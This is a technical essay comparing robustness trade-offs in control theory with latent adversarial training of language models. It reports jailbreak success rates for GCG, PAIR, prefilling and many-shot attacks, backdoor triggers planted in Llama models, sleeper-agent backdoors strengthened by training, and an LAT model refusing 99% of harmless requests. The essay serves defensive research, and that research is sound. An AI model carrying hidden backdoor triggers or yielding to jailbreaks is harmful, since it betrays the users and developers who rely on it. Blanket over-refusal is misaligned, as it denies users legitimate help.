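$$\mathrm{NC}(K_\gamma)-\mathrm{NC}(K_*)\ge\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_{\min}(P_*)^2}{\gamma^2-\sigma_{\min}(P_*)}\right)^2\frac{\sigma_{\min}(R+B^\top P_*B)}{\|R+B^\top M_\gamma B\|^2}\,\big\|B^\top W_\infty(A+BK_*,I)\big\|^2\,\sigma_{\min}(A+BK_*)^2.$$

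$M_\gamma$ is the robust counterpart of $P_*$. The matrix $W_\infty(A+BK_*,I)$ is another gramian, with the disturbance in place of the controller's input. Lee and colleagues call it a "disturbability gramian", because it is large when disturbances can easily move the system under its ordinary controller. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $\gamma^{-4}$ as $\gamma$ grows. The extra cost in the one-step example, $1/\big(2(2\gamma^2-1)^2\big)$, shrinks at the same rate, since it is about $1/(8\gamma^4)$ for large $\gamma$.

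A system with one number shows how much controllability matters. Suppose the error carries over from step to step, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t+w_t+\delta_t$, where $b$ is the strength of the engine. Let the noise have variance 1 and let errors and effort have equal weight. Solving Lee and colleagues' equations gives these costs per step with no adversary present:

| Engine strength $b$ | $\gamma^2$ | Ordinary controller | Robust controller | Extra cost |
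|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.618 | 1.620 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.618 | 1.625 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.562 | 2.731 | 6.6% |

Halving $\gamma^2$ roughly quadruples the gap, as expected from the $\gamma^{-4}$ rate. Halving the engine's strength makes the gap about 24 times as large. With the weaker engine, the smallest reachable $\gamma^2$ rises from 2 to 5, so $\gamma^2=10$ is a more demanding target. In the middle row, the lower bound on the gap is 0.0028 and the true gap is 0.0070.

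Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated system with two state variables. When they weakened the link from the controller's input to one of the variables, the trade-off curve moved upward and widened. Strengthening the link helped only up to a point, because it also amplified disturbances.

The theorems compare controllers at a fixed penalty $\gamma$ rather than a fixed budget. In their 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues conjecture that controllability has a similar effect when the budget is fixed, and their simulations support this. They also study state estimation, where the corresponding quantity is observability, which is how well the state can be inferred from the measurements. In simulations with partial measurements, poor controllability and poor observability together made the trade-off worse.

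### What would controllability mean in a network?

No theorem extends these bounds to a transformer, so any counterpart of controllability is conjecture. In LAT, the developer acts on the model by changing its weights, so a natural counterpart would be how well the trainable weights can change the model's response to harmful requests without changing its response to harmless ones. If every available change shifts both responses together, the developer can't make the model refuse more harmful requests without also making it refuse more harmless ones.

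One could estimate this from the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its trainable weights, measured on both kinds of prompt. If the conjecture is right, low-rank adapters, which can change a model in fewer ways than full fine-tuning, would lose more ordinary performance for the same robustness. A developer could test this by training adapters of several ranks to the same attack success rate and comparing their benchmark scores. No published LAT experiment appears to have made this comparison.

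Observability suggests a different limit. If a model's activations barely distinguish a chemistry student's question from a poisoner's, no later layer can reliably answer one and refuse the other. Better training data might help, but training against a stronger attacker would not.

The disturbability gramian has a more direct counterpart, which is how much the remaining layers amplify a perturbation. By analogy with the lower bound, protecting a layer should reduce ordinary performance most where small perturbations have large effects, but this is also untested.

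### What LAT cost two Llama models

Researchers first measured the trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance extensively in image classifiers. Casper and colleagues cite work from 2018 onward showing that adversarial training typically lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and note that developers may avoid it for that reason. Such results also prompted Lee and colleagues to look for an equivalent trade-off in control theory.

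For language models, the most detailed figures come from Sheshadri and colleagues. They compared the original Llama 3 8B chat model with two fine-tuned versions. One had ordinary refusal training. The other also had adversarial training with perturbed embeddings and LAT. Attack figures are the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
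|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| MT-Bench | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Training compute, relative | 0 | 1 | 9 |

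MT-Bench grades answers to open-ended questions. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for tokens that stop the model from refusing. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying.

The fall in MMLU is probably real, since the standard error over three training runs was 0.009. The difference in MT-Bench scores is too small to distinguish from noise. Refusal training alone cut the success of most attacks without measurably reducing ordinary performance. The adversarial training then cut the attacks' remaining success by at least half and accounted for the whole loss on MMLU. This resembles the one-step example, in which the first gains in robustness reduce ordinary performance the least, although PAIR is an exception because refusal training made the model more vulnerable to it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not train a Llama 3 model on embedding attacks alone, so the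 loss on MMLU could come from those attacks, from LAT, or from both.

The experiments on Llama 2 7B compared LAT with other kinds of adversarial training. The original model scored 0.464 on MMLU and complied with 97.6% of harmless requests. R2D2, which trains on adversarial strings of tokens, lowered these to 0.441 and 93.8%. Embedding attacks alone gave 0.448 and 94.4%. Adding LAT to the embedding attacks gave a higher MMLU score than either method, 96.2% compliance, and the best average robustness. This combination scored 0.586 on MT-Bench, which was better than R2D2's 0.569 but worse than the 0.622 from embedding attacks alone. On this model, LAT recovered some, but not all, of the ordinary performance that other adversarial training had lost.

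LAT also needed far less computation than R2D2. Measured in forward and backward passes, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training, while training with embedding attacks took nine times as much, with or without LAT. R2D2 therefore took more than 700 times as many passes as LAT, but about 36 times as many GPU hours. GPU hours better indicate what a developer would pay, because the pass count ignores how many passes a GPU can run at once.

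The measured trade-off between safety and capability also depends on the grader used to decide whether an attack succeeded. Many-shot attacks on the original Llama 2 succeeded 20.8% of the time under the grader that Sheshadri and colleagues mainly used, but 94.9% of the time under the grader from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The defences ranked similarly under both graders, but the number of MMLU points lost per successful attack prevented would change with the grader.

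On Llama 3, targeted LAT harmed general performance more than untargeted LAT but protected much better against prefilling and GCG. LAT did even less harm when used to remove backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues added it to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. In nine of ten comparisons, LAT lowered MMLU scores by one percentage point or less, and in the tenth by 2.3. A safety grader scored one backdoored model's replies to prompts with the trigger at −1.3 on average after preference optimisation alone and 2.8 with LAT. On prompts without the trigger, the model's score fell only from 4.1 to 3.9.

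### Pareto curves against other adversarial training

Each LAT run gives one combination of robustness and ordinary performance. Casper and colleagues trained with several values of $\epsilon$, so they could draw a Pareto frontier for LAT and compare it with those for random latent perturbations and for ordinary adversarial training, which perturbed image pixels or text embeddings.

For the image classifier, every model on the frontier was trained with LAT. Casper and colleagues found that LAT enlarged the area under the curve 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by a patch on the image. For trojans triggered by a natural feature, it did so by only 1.5% more. For the text classifier, which had to detect descriptions of people being injured, the advantage was about 1%. On this task, LAT helped most in the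 middle of the curve, where models balance the two aims, and other methods sometimes did better at the ends.

The results for Llama 2 7B depended on the data. Casper and colleagues tried to make the model worse at producing undesirable text while keeping its performance on desirable text. On BeaverTails, a dataset of replies labelled harmful or harmless, LAT did better than embedding attacks on both measures. On Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected replies, the results of every method fell roughly on one line, so whatever changed the model's loss on one kind of text also changed it on the other. Casper and colleagues think the two kinds of text were too similar. This is the closest any LAT experiment has come to showing a limit like the one conjectured above, where no available change can separate good behavior from bad. For removing trojans, LAT did better on Anthropic's data, while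 embedding attacks did better on BeaverTails.

These curves probably make LAT look somewhat better than it is. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by looking for high clean and robust performance, while ordinary adversarial training involves no choice of layer. They also found LAT less predictable and harder to configure, so a developer with time for only a few runs might not reach the frontier they reported.

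### How both measures can improve

Even if robustness and ordinary performance trade off, LAT can beat another method on both, because the trade-off applies only on the frontier, where improving one means worsening the other. Suppose a badly tuned controller in the one-step example uses $u=-0.2$. Its cost is 0.68 with no disturbance and 1.32 under the worst disturbance up to 1/3. Changing to $u=-0.55$ lowers these costs to 0.51 and 0.92, which is possible because the original controller was far from the frontier.

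Lee and colleagues' theorems measure the loss of ordinary performance relative to $K_*$, which has the lowest possible ordinary cost, so any departure from it must make ordinary performance worse. Nobody knows where the corresponding point lies for a language model. Developers train chat models on limited data, stop training when it is convenient, and do not optimise for MMLU, so a chat model may well have room to improve in both robustness and ordinary performance.

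Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on unlearning hazardous knowledge are consistent with this. They first added LAT to gradient ascent, a crude method that trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text. The model's score on a hazardous-biology test fell from 0.374 to 0.269, close to chance, while its score on AGIEval, a collection of standardised exams, rose from 0.302 to 0.321. When they added LAT to RMU, a stronger method, unlearning also improved, but AGIEval fell from 0.358 to 0.337 and MMLU fell by 1.2 percentage points. The gains for gradient ascent are noisy, and two methods are too few to establish that LAT's effect on general performance depends on the strength of the method it is added to.

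Casper and colleagues' frontiers show that LAT often reduces ordinary performance less than other adversarial training does, but they don't establish that LAT keeps performance as high as it would be if the model were left alone.

Ordinary conditions may differ from the ones a designer optimised for. Lee and colleagues tested four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747. Under zero-mean random noise, the ordinary controller did best and the adversarially robust one came close. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the adversarially robust controller beat the other three, although it wasn't designed for that drift. A language model's users also send prompts unlike its training data, so some protection against perturbations could improve everyday performance. Casper and colleagues cite earlier studies in which latent adversarial training raised image models' accuracy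 on unaltered images.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares LAT with a defence that does not change the model's weights. The defence uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that change when someone wraps a harmful request in a jailbreak, then shifts those features back while the model runs. The researchers tested four models with two to nine billion weights and measured utility by averaging scores for MMLU, fluency, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as to use a required format.

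On Llama 3.1 8B, the feature-based defence was about as safe as LAT and kept considerably more utility. On the other three models, LAT achieved greater safety than the feature-based defence could. The researchers compared one LAT model with a curve of settings for their own defence, because they could adjust its strength after training. For each permitted loss of utility, they chose the safest setting that kept the drop in each of the three measures within that limit. A developer could draw a similar curve for LAT by training several models with different budgets, but this would take several times the computation.

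The same experiments show that MMLU alone can understate the loss in ordinary performance. As the feature-based defence grew stronger, IFEval scores fell almost linearly, while MMLU scores barely changed on most models. Jailbreaks are sets of instructions, so a model that learns to resist them may also get worse at following legitimate instructions.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* also applies LAT beyond refusals, using it to stop models from repeating private data in their inputs. The loss penalizes leaks under the worst perturbation and, with weight $\beta$, drift from the original model, so $\beta$ directly controls the trade-off between the two. The full system, which also checks and rewrites outputs, lost less than six percentage points on general benchmarks. This figure is imprecise because each benchmark had 100 test questions, which gives a score near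 70% a standard error of about 4.6 points. Training also included 100 questions from each benchmark to preserve utility, so performance on unrelated tasks may have fallen further.

### Refusing harmless requests

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports the largest recorded loss in ordinary performance. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with standard targeted LAT and with their own version, in which the model learns to disagree with statements such as "I insult people". They then tested each model on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless requests that sound toxic. The original model refused 53% of them, their version 66%, and the standard LAT model 99%, although both trained models resisted attacks about equally well.

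Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal this problem. The researchers had stopped standard LAT when the model's scores on general knowledge, arithmetic and factual accuracy began to fall, so those scores had barely dropped. Such tests contain few sensitive questions, and a model that refuses everything alarming can still pass them. Training seems to have lowered the refusal threshold described earlier without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

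Differences between the tests and between the models may explain why this result is so far from the 99.8% compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues measured on Llama 3. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of harmful ones, and the original Llama 3 answered all of them. OR-Bench's hard set consists of prompts that widely used models tend to refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase, whereas the OR-Bench judge, another language model, also counted replies that declined and offered an alternative. The Llama 3 model was penalized during training for drifting from the original, while the Qwen model was trained further on harmless conversations. The 99% figure needs replication because it comes from one model, trained by researchers who were proposing a rival method, but it does show that an easy compliance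 test cannot rule out severe over-refusal.

Given the gap between 66% and 99%, this standard LAT model was probably far from the frontier. Better training data may be the easiest way to move closer. The standard version used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones, and the personality version used 66 statements. When the researchers reversed or shuffled the answers to these statements, or used irrelevant traits, the model could still reach an attack success rate of 5%, but it scored much lower on a short version of MMLU.

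The personality method also reduced ordinary performance. On Mistral-7B, eight training steps cut GCG's success rate from 78% to 3% and left MMLU at 0.61, but accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The researchers used a budget of $\epsilon=6$, although increases beyond 1 brought little further protection. If the loss in performance grew with the square of the budget, as it does in the one-step example, most of the loss would come from the part of the budget that adds little protection. Networks may not follow that rule, and the attacker may not have used its whole budget, but it would be easy to test a smaller budget by retraining with $\epsilon=1$ and counting the harmless requests that the model refuses.

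## Does protection in one place create weakness in another?

Training a language model to resist one attack sometimes makes it more vulnerable to another, but no known law makes this unavoidable. Such a trade-off is unavoidable in most practical linear feedback loops. Bode's integral, which Hendrik Bode published in 1945, shows that feedback which suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. The theorem doesn't apply to a transformer's forward pass. In some experiments on language models, reducing one weakness does seem to have increased another, while in others training reduced every weakness the researchers measured.

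### Bode's integral

A car on cruise control meets slow disturbances, such as long hills, and fast ones, such as gusts of wind. Engineers describe both as sums of sine waves, each with a frequency $\omega$ in radians per second. A linear loop whose equations stay constant turns a sine wave into another of the same frequency, so an engineer can ask how much feedback shrinks or enlarges the effect of each wave. The answer is the size of the sensitivity function,

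$$S(j\omega)=\frac{1}{1+L(j\omega)},$$

where $j$ is the square root of −1 and $L$ is the loop gain, the combined effect of controller and plant on a wave that makes one trip around the loop. If $|S|$ is 0.1, feedback removes 90% of the disturbance's effect. If $|S|$ is 2, feedback doubles it.

Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of $|S|$ over all frequencies:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k).$$

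The $p_k$ are the unstable poles of $L$, whose real parts are the rates at which errors would grow without feedback. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If there are no unstable poles, the right side is zero, so the negative and positive areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. According to *Bode Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011), this formula holds if the loop is linear, its equations don't change over time, it is stable with the controller running, and $L$ falls at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies. Real machines usually meet the last condition because they can't follow very fast commands.

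Suppose a controller cuts $|S|$ to 0.1 at frequencies up to 1 rad/s, and the engine is too slow above 10 rad/s for feedback to have any effect, so $|S|=1$ there. The suppressed range contributes $\ln 0.1=-2.30$ to the integral. The 9 rad/s in between must contribute $+2.30$, an average of 0.256 per rad/s, so the average amplification there is $e^{0.256}$, or about 1.29. If the plant also has an unstable pole at 1, that range must contribute $2.30+\pi=5.44$, and the average amplification rises to 1.83. With an upper limit of 5 rad/s instead of 10, the average amplification is 1.78 without the unstable pole and 3.90 with it.

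The peak of $|S|$ is at least as high as this average, and a high peak means that a small modelling error can make the loop unstable. Flight control designers typically require a phase margin of 45 degrees. A peak of 1.29 guarantees about 46 degrees, while a peak of 1.83 guarantees only 32.

This limit constrained the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer re-examines an estimate by the control engineer Gunter Stein, who assumed an unstable pole at 6, good performance up to 3 rad/s, and no useful control above 40 rad/s. With a simplified shape for $|S|$, the integral gives a peak of about 1.73, which guarantees a phase margin of only 34 degrees. Stein recalled that the design teams had argued for years about which of them was doing something wrong, although the aircraft itself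 made the requirement hard to meet. Grauer disputes Stein's reasons for choosing 40 rad/s but finds the same pattern in detailed models of the jet. Under its normal control system, the phase margin was 49 degrees at a flight condition with a pole at 1.5 and 35 degrees at one with a pole at 5.1.

When $L$ falls more slowly than the theorem requires, the areas need not cancel. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give the example $L(s)=(s+1)/s^2$, for which the integral is $-\pi/2$, so feedback suppresses more than it amplifies. They explain the result by speed. The real part of each pole sets how fast one component of the system's response dies away, and a more negative value means a faster decay. For a loop with no unstable poles in $L$, they prove that

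$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\frac{\pi}{2}\sum_i(\tilde p_i-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ are the poles without feedback and $\tilde p_i$ the poles with it. In the example, feedback moves two poles from zero to $-0.5\pm0.87j$. Their sum falls by 1, which gives $-\pi/2$. If $L$ falls as fast as $1/\omega^2$, feedback can speed up some components only by slowing others, so the sum stays the same and the integral is zero.

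### Doyle's wider claim

John Doyle, one of the founders of robust control, has argued that the same pattern appears far beyond linear loops. In his view, systems that cope well with the disturbances they were built or evolved for become fragile to unexpected ones. *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002) defines fragility as the logarithm of $|S|$ and calls Bode's integral a law of "conservation of fragility". It then extends the idea to aircraft, cells and the immune system, which protects the body from parasites but can cause fatal disease if a small fault turns it against the body's own tissue. This extension is not a theorem, and Csete and Doyle write that such trade-offs "presumably" dominate evolution and biology.

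Carlson and Doyle illustrate the claim with a toy model of a forest in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. A forester plants trees on a 32-by-32 grid, knowing where sparks are likely to land. A spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it, so the forester leaves some squares empty as firebreaks. The best layouts have small patches of trees where sparks are common and large patches where they are rare. On average, trees still stand on more than 90% of the squares after a spark. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones.

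A more cautious forester can avoid the worst fires with little loss of yield. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, gave large losses extra weight in a 128-by-128 version of the model. This eliminated fires that destroy the whole forest and lowered the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900 or 0.888, depending on the degree of caution. They conjecture that the cautious forest would also suffer less from faulty firebreaks and misplaced sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. They note that caution could reduce average results more in other models. In the forest model, though, fragility comes from what the forester chose to optimise, and nothing corresponds to the fixed total in Bode's integral.

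Later work mostly states the thesis more cautiously. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) describes robustness and fragility as "inevitably intertwined", while *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) argues that complexity added for robustness can create new fragility. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) treats the idea as a hypothesis and tests it on three models of the cell cycle. *Complexity and Fragility in Stability for Linear Systems* (Ames and Doyle) proves a related theorem, in which fragility is the inverse of the distance to the nearest unstable system. If a linear system's proof of stability is complex, in a sense the paper defines, the system must be fragile. However, this theorem doesn't show that making a system robust in one respect makes it fragile in another.

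### Does a language model have a feedback loop?

Bode's integral does not limit what LAT can do to a single forward pass, because a forward pass has no feedback loop and so no loop gain $L$ to put into the formula. A forward pass also has no useful frequency axis, since a frequency response requires the same equations at every step and a transformer's layers differ.

Looped language models come closer, since they send the activations through the same layers several times. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) tested two of them, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, after several kinds of safety training. With supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation, the smaller model resisted jailbreaks well after two passes but much less well after three or four. The larger model was most vulnerable after three. SafeBridge, the paper's own training method, gave the lowest attack success at every depth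 on both models, which suggests that this pattern is not a waterbed effect, although it resembles one. Four passes through a nonlinear block are also too few for a meaningful frequency response.

Writing a reply creates a feedback loop, because the model reads its own earlier words before choosing the next one. This loop runs in discrete steps, and Bode's integral has a discrete-time version. If a linear loop is stable, has a delay of at least one step, and has no unstable poles in $L$, the logarithm of $|S|$ averages zero across all frequencies, from a constant disturbance to one that changes sign at every step. Text generation has the required delay, since a word can influence only later words. If the other conditions held, cutting sensitivity to 0.1 over the lowest tenth of the frequencies would force an average amplification of 1.29 over the rest.

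To apply the theorem to a chatbot, researchers would have to establish several things:

- A numerical signal, such as the distance of the activations from those of a normal refusal, responds almost linearly to small disturbances. Sampling makes this difficult, because a small change in probability either changes the next word or has no effect on it.
- The loop's equations stay roughly constant as the reply grows, although attention reads a longer text at each step.
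- The reply is long enough for frequencies to be useful. Seiler (2019), in *Robust Control*, points out that classical margins assume an unlimited time horizon and recommends other measures, such as total amplification, for processes that end.
- There is a meaningful "no feedback" case for comparison, perhaps a model that can't read its own reply.

An agent that acts on its surroundings could be easier to analyse. Suppose an agent reads the load on a group of servers every minute and decides how many to run. Both quantities are numbers, so an engineer could add small waves to the load and record how the agent responds. If the response were nearly linear and constant over time, Bode's integral would limit this agent like any other controller. If it handled slow changes very well, it would overreact to faster ones. Seiler lists as an open question how such limits affect policies trained by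 reinforcement learning.

Even a successful proof of this kind would concern the frequencies of a disturbance, so it wouldn't imply that a model trained to resist GCG's token strings must become weaker against PAIR's rewritten requests. For loops with several signals, Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove a version that uses the determinant of $S$, so suppression in one direction can balance amplification in another at the same frequency. But jailbreak methods are not directions in a linear loop, so a law about them would need a separate proof.

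### Cases where training increased a weakness

The clearest case outside language models is an image classifier that Casper and colleagues trained against small pixel changes. In most runs, most saved versions were less robust than before this training to 18 kinds of attack that the training didn't include. But some versions improved, and earlier researchers had found that the same kind of training could help against the same family of attacks, so the harm seems to depend on the training settings.

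Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in Llama 2 7B, each of which made the model produce a meaningless string when a certain keyword appeared. With some settings and stopping times, later training on clean text made a trojan more entrenched, meaning the model assigned its string a higher probability. This happened when the training used embedding attacks, LAT and even random perturbations. Random perturbations involve no attacker, so the cause may have been something about fine-tuning in general rather than the pressure of an attack.

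LAT removed these trojans better than embedding attacks did when the developer used Anthropic's data, but worse with BeaverTails. A law that tied each gain in robustness to an equal loss should not depend on which harmless conversations the developer used.

Other researchers have seen similar harm. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a "sleeper agent" backdoor that made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor. In Sheshadri and colleagues' work, ordinary refusal training made Llama 3 8B more vulnerable to PAIR while protecting it against the other attacks. The LAT model that refused less after losing its own refusal direction doesn't count as another example, because its result was too close to the original model's.

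A safety intervention can also help in one language and do harm in another. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tested an intervention in groups of Llama 3.3 70B agents. It improved the groups' behavior by about 1.8 standard deviations in English but worsened it by about 0.8 in Japanese. In a comparison with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, all three models showed the benefit in English but only Llama showed the harm in Japanese, so the benefit can occur without the harm.

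### Cases where it did not

Targeted LAT provides the strongest evidence that a developer can remove a hidden weakness without knowing what triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues worked with five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model gave helpful answers to harmful requests when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), alone or with LAT, using a separate collection of harmful text instead of replies produced by the backdoors. In some runs they also gave the training a set of guessed triggers that a red team had reconstructed. A reward model then scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for the four models with the triggers listed:

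| Trigger | Trigger present, before training | After DPO | After DPO with LAT | With LAT and guessed triggers | No trigger, after DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone strengthened the backdoor and left the score at −12.7. LAT with guessed triggers raised the score to 2.4. Sheshadri and colleagues consider removal successful in all five cases, but every trigger in the table still made replies less safe after training. For ILoveAppleJuice, the gap between prompts with and without the trigger was almost four points.

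The type of attack probably explains much of the difference from Casper and colleagues' results. Sheshadri and colleagues' attack pushed the activations toward harmful replies, as the triggers did. Nothing in Casper and colleagues' untargeted attack directed the model toward a meaningless string. The experiments also differed in their models and training losses, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, targeted LAT will work best on backdoors whose effects the developer can roughly guess.

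Protection also carried over between languages in Sheshadri and colleagues' Harry Potter unlearning experiment. Adding LAT lowered the model's familiarity score from 0.038 to 0.012 on questions in Spanish and from 0.066 to 0.034 under jailbreak prompts. The score also fell in the other three tests.

A defence for audio-language models, which take speech as input, shows a milder pattern. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that unsafe replies fell from 17.9% to 0.4% on average when training included the benchmark used for testing, and to 2.6% when it did not. The protection was weaker on unfamiliar attacks, but the models were still much safer than before. These averages cover 18 pairs of models and benchmarks, so they could hide a rise in unsafe replies for one pair.

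### A conserved quantity or overfitting?

Total attack success cannot be conserved, because a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak. Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama 3 model with LAT resisted all six tested attacks better than the original did, and it still answered nearly all harmless requests. A conservation law would at least have to count wrongful refusals as well as jailbreaks. In the earlier threshold example, moving the threshold doesn't change the sum of the two margins, but training can change that sum by moving the activations apart.

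Without further assumptions, no experiment could disprove the claim that a language model's total weakness is conserved, because the weakness could have moved to an attack nobody tried. Bode's integral avoids this problem by covering every frequency, but nobody has a complete list of attacks on a language model or an agreed way to weight them.

Overfitting is a simpler explanation. A model trained against strings of strange tokens may learn to refuse whenever it sees such tokens, which doesn't help against a fluent harmful request. It may even become more vulnerable to fluent requests if this shortcut replaces a more general way of judging what the user wants. If this explanation is right, the damage should vary with the data, the settings and when training stops, as it did for Casper and colleagues, and more varied training should help.

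An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying how many kinds of attack a model trains against. Researchers could choose at random which of ten kinds to include, keep the number of examples and training steps the same, and measure how the odds of success change for the kinds left out. If the sum of the log odds were conserved, cutting the odds for one kind to a tenth would multiply the odds for the other nine by 1.29 on average, and cutting five kinds to a tenth would multiply the odds for the other five by ten. If overfitting were the explanation instead, the attacks left out would become less successful as training became more varied. For LAT, the ten kinds could be ten layers, with the attacker perturbing some during training and researchers measuring the margin at the others.

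The comparison would need control runs with random perturbations and others with no perturbations, since Casper and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning might entrench a trojan even without an attacker. The models compared should also refuse about the same share of harmless requests.

Researchers could avoid the problem of untested attacks by using a very small model. With a vocabulary of 30 tokens and prompts of four tokens, there are only 810,000 possible prompts, so they could test every one before and after training. If training on some prompts always moved the failures to others and left the total unchanged, whatever the data or random seed, that would be evidence for conservation, at least in small models. If the total fell, a conservation law could not hold for transformers in general. No one appears to have published either experiment.

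## Can a model trained to be optimal still be fragile?

A controller can be optimal for its stated problem and still fail when the plant's gain is 1% higher than the designer assumed. Chat models have a similar weakness. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on ten harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.2% to 85.2%. The first result is a theorem about a linear system and the second is a measurement, but in both cases the designers optimised without allowing for the change that broke the system. Latent adversarial training (LAT) allows for changes to a model's activations but not to its weights, and so far it has done little to protect models against weight changes.

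### Doyle's counterexample

If a controller can measure a plant's full state, the linear-quadratic design has generous stability margins. Under standard assumptions, the gain at the plant's input can halve or rise without limit without destabilizing the system, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. Real sensors usually measure only part of the state, so designers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the rest and is optimal for the assumed noise. The combination is called an LQG controller. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margins.

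The proof is a plant with two states:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+mu+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

The dots mark rates of change. The controller sets $u$ and receives only $y$, which is the first state plus measurement noise $v$ of intensity 1. A disturbance $w$ of intensity $\sigma$ acts on both states. The true gain is $m$, but the designer assumes it is 1. The cost is the long-run average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$.

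The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by $-f$, where $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$. The optimal estimator predicts each measurement and corrects both estimates by $d$ times the prediction error, where $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. With $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10.

The loop is stable if every root of its characteristic polynomial has a negative real part. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works out the polynomial as

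$$s^4+(d+f-4)s^3+(6-2d-2f+df)s^2+\big(d+f-4+2(m-1)df\big)s+1+(1-m)df.$$

For $f=d=10$ this becomes

$$s^4+16s^3+66s^2+(200m-184)s+(101-100m).$$

Stability requires every coefficient to be positive, so $m$ must be below 1.01. The full Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on the coefficients, also requires $m$ to be above about 0.93. An engine 1% stronger than expected would destabilise the loop. With $f=d=10{,}000$, an error of one part in a million is enough to do so.

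The estimator causes the problem. It infers the unmeasured state partly by predicting the effect of each command, and these predictions assume $m=1$. If the true gain is higher, the controller's commands introduce errors into the estimates, and the controller then acts on those estimates. At $m=1.02$, errors double only about every 16 time units, so a short test might miss the failure.

An optimal controller has the lowest possible cost when $m=1$, but its cost can still become infinite at $m=1.01$.

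### How much depends on the noise model

The example relies on an unusual assumption, that a single disturbance pushes both states equally. If the designer instead assumes that the disturbance enters only where the input does, in the second equation, the margins improve. Keeping $q=60$ and repeating the stability test gives:

| Design | Gains $m$ for which the loop is stable |
|---|---|
| Controller measures both states | Above 0.2 |
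| Disturbance on both states, $\sigma=60$ | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| Disturbance at the input only, $\sigma=60$ | 0.69 to 1.13 |
| Disturbance at the input only, $\sigma=1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.27 to 3.14 |

The noise in the last row is far greater than the plant is likely to have. Engineers deliberately assume such fictitious noise in a method called loop transfer recovery, which restores much of the full-state margin but makes the estimator react more strongly to measurement noise. With Doyle's own noise model, no choice of weights helps much. The smallest possible value of both $f$ and $d$ is 4, and even at that value the gain can rise by only 6.25%.

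Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, calls the full-state margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" because adding an estimator makes the controller so fragile. The table suggests that this is too strong as a general rule, since some optimal estimators leave wide margins. But even the full-state design can have an arbitrarily small margin against other changes to the plant, as in an example by Zhang and Fu that Holmberg discusses in *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"*. Zhang and Fu proposed a remedy, but Holmberg found that it did not stabilise even the exact plant.

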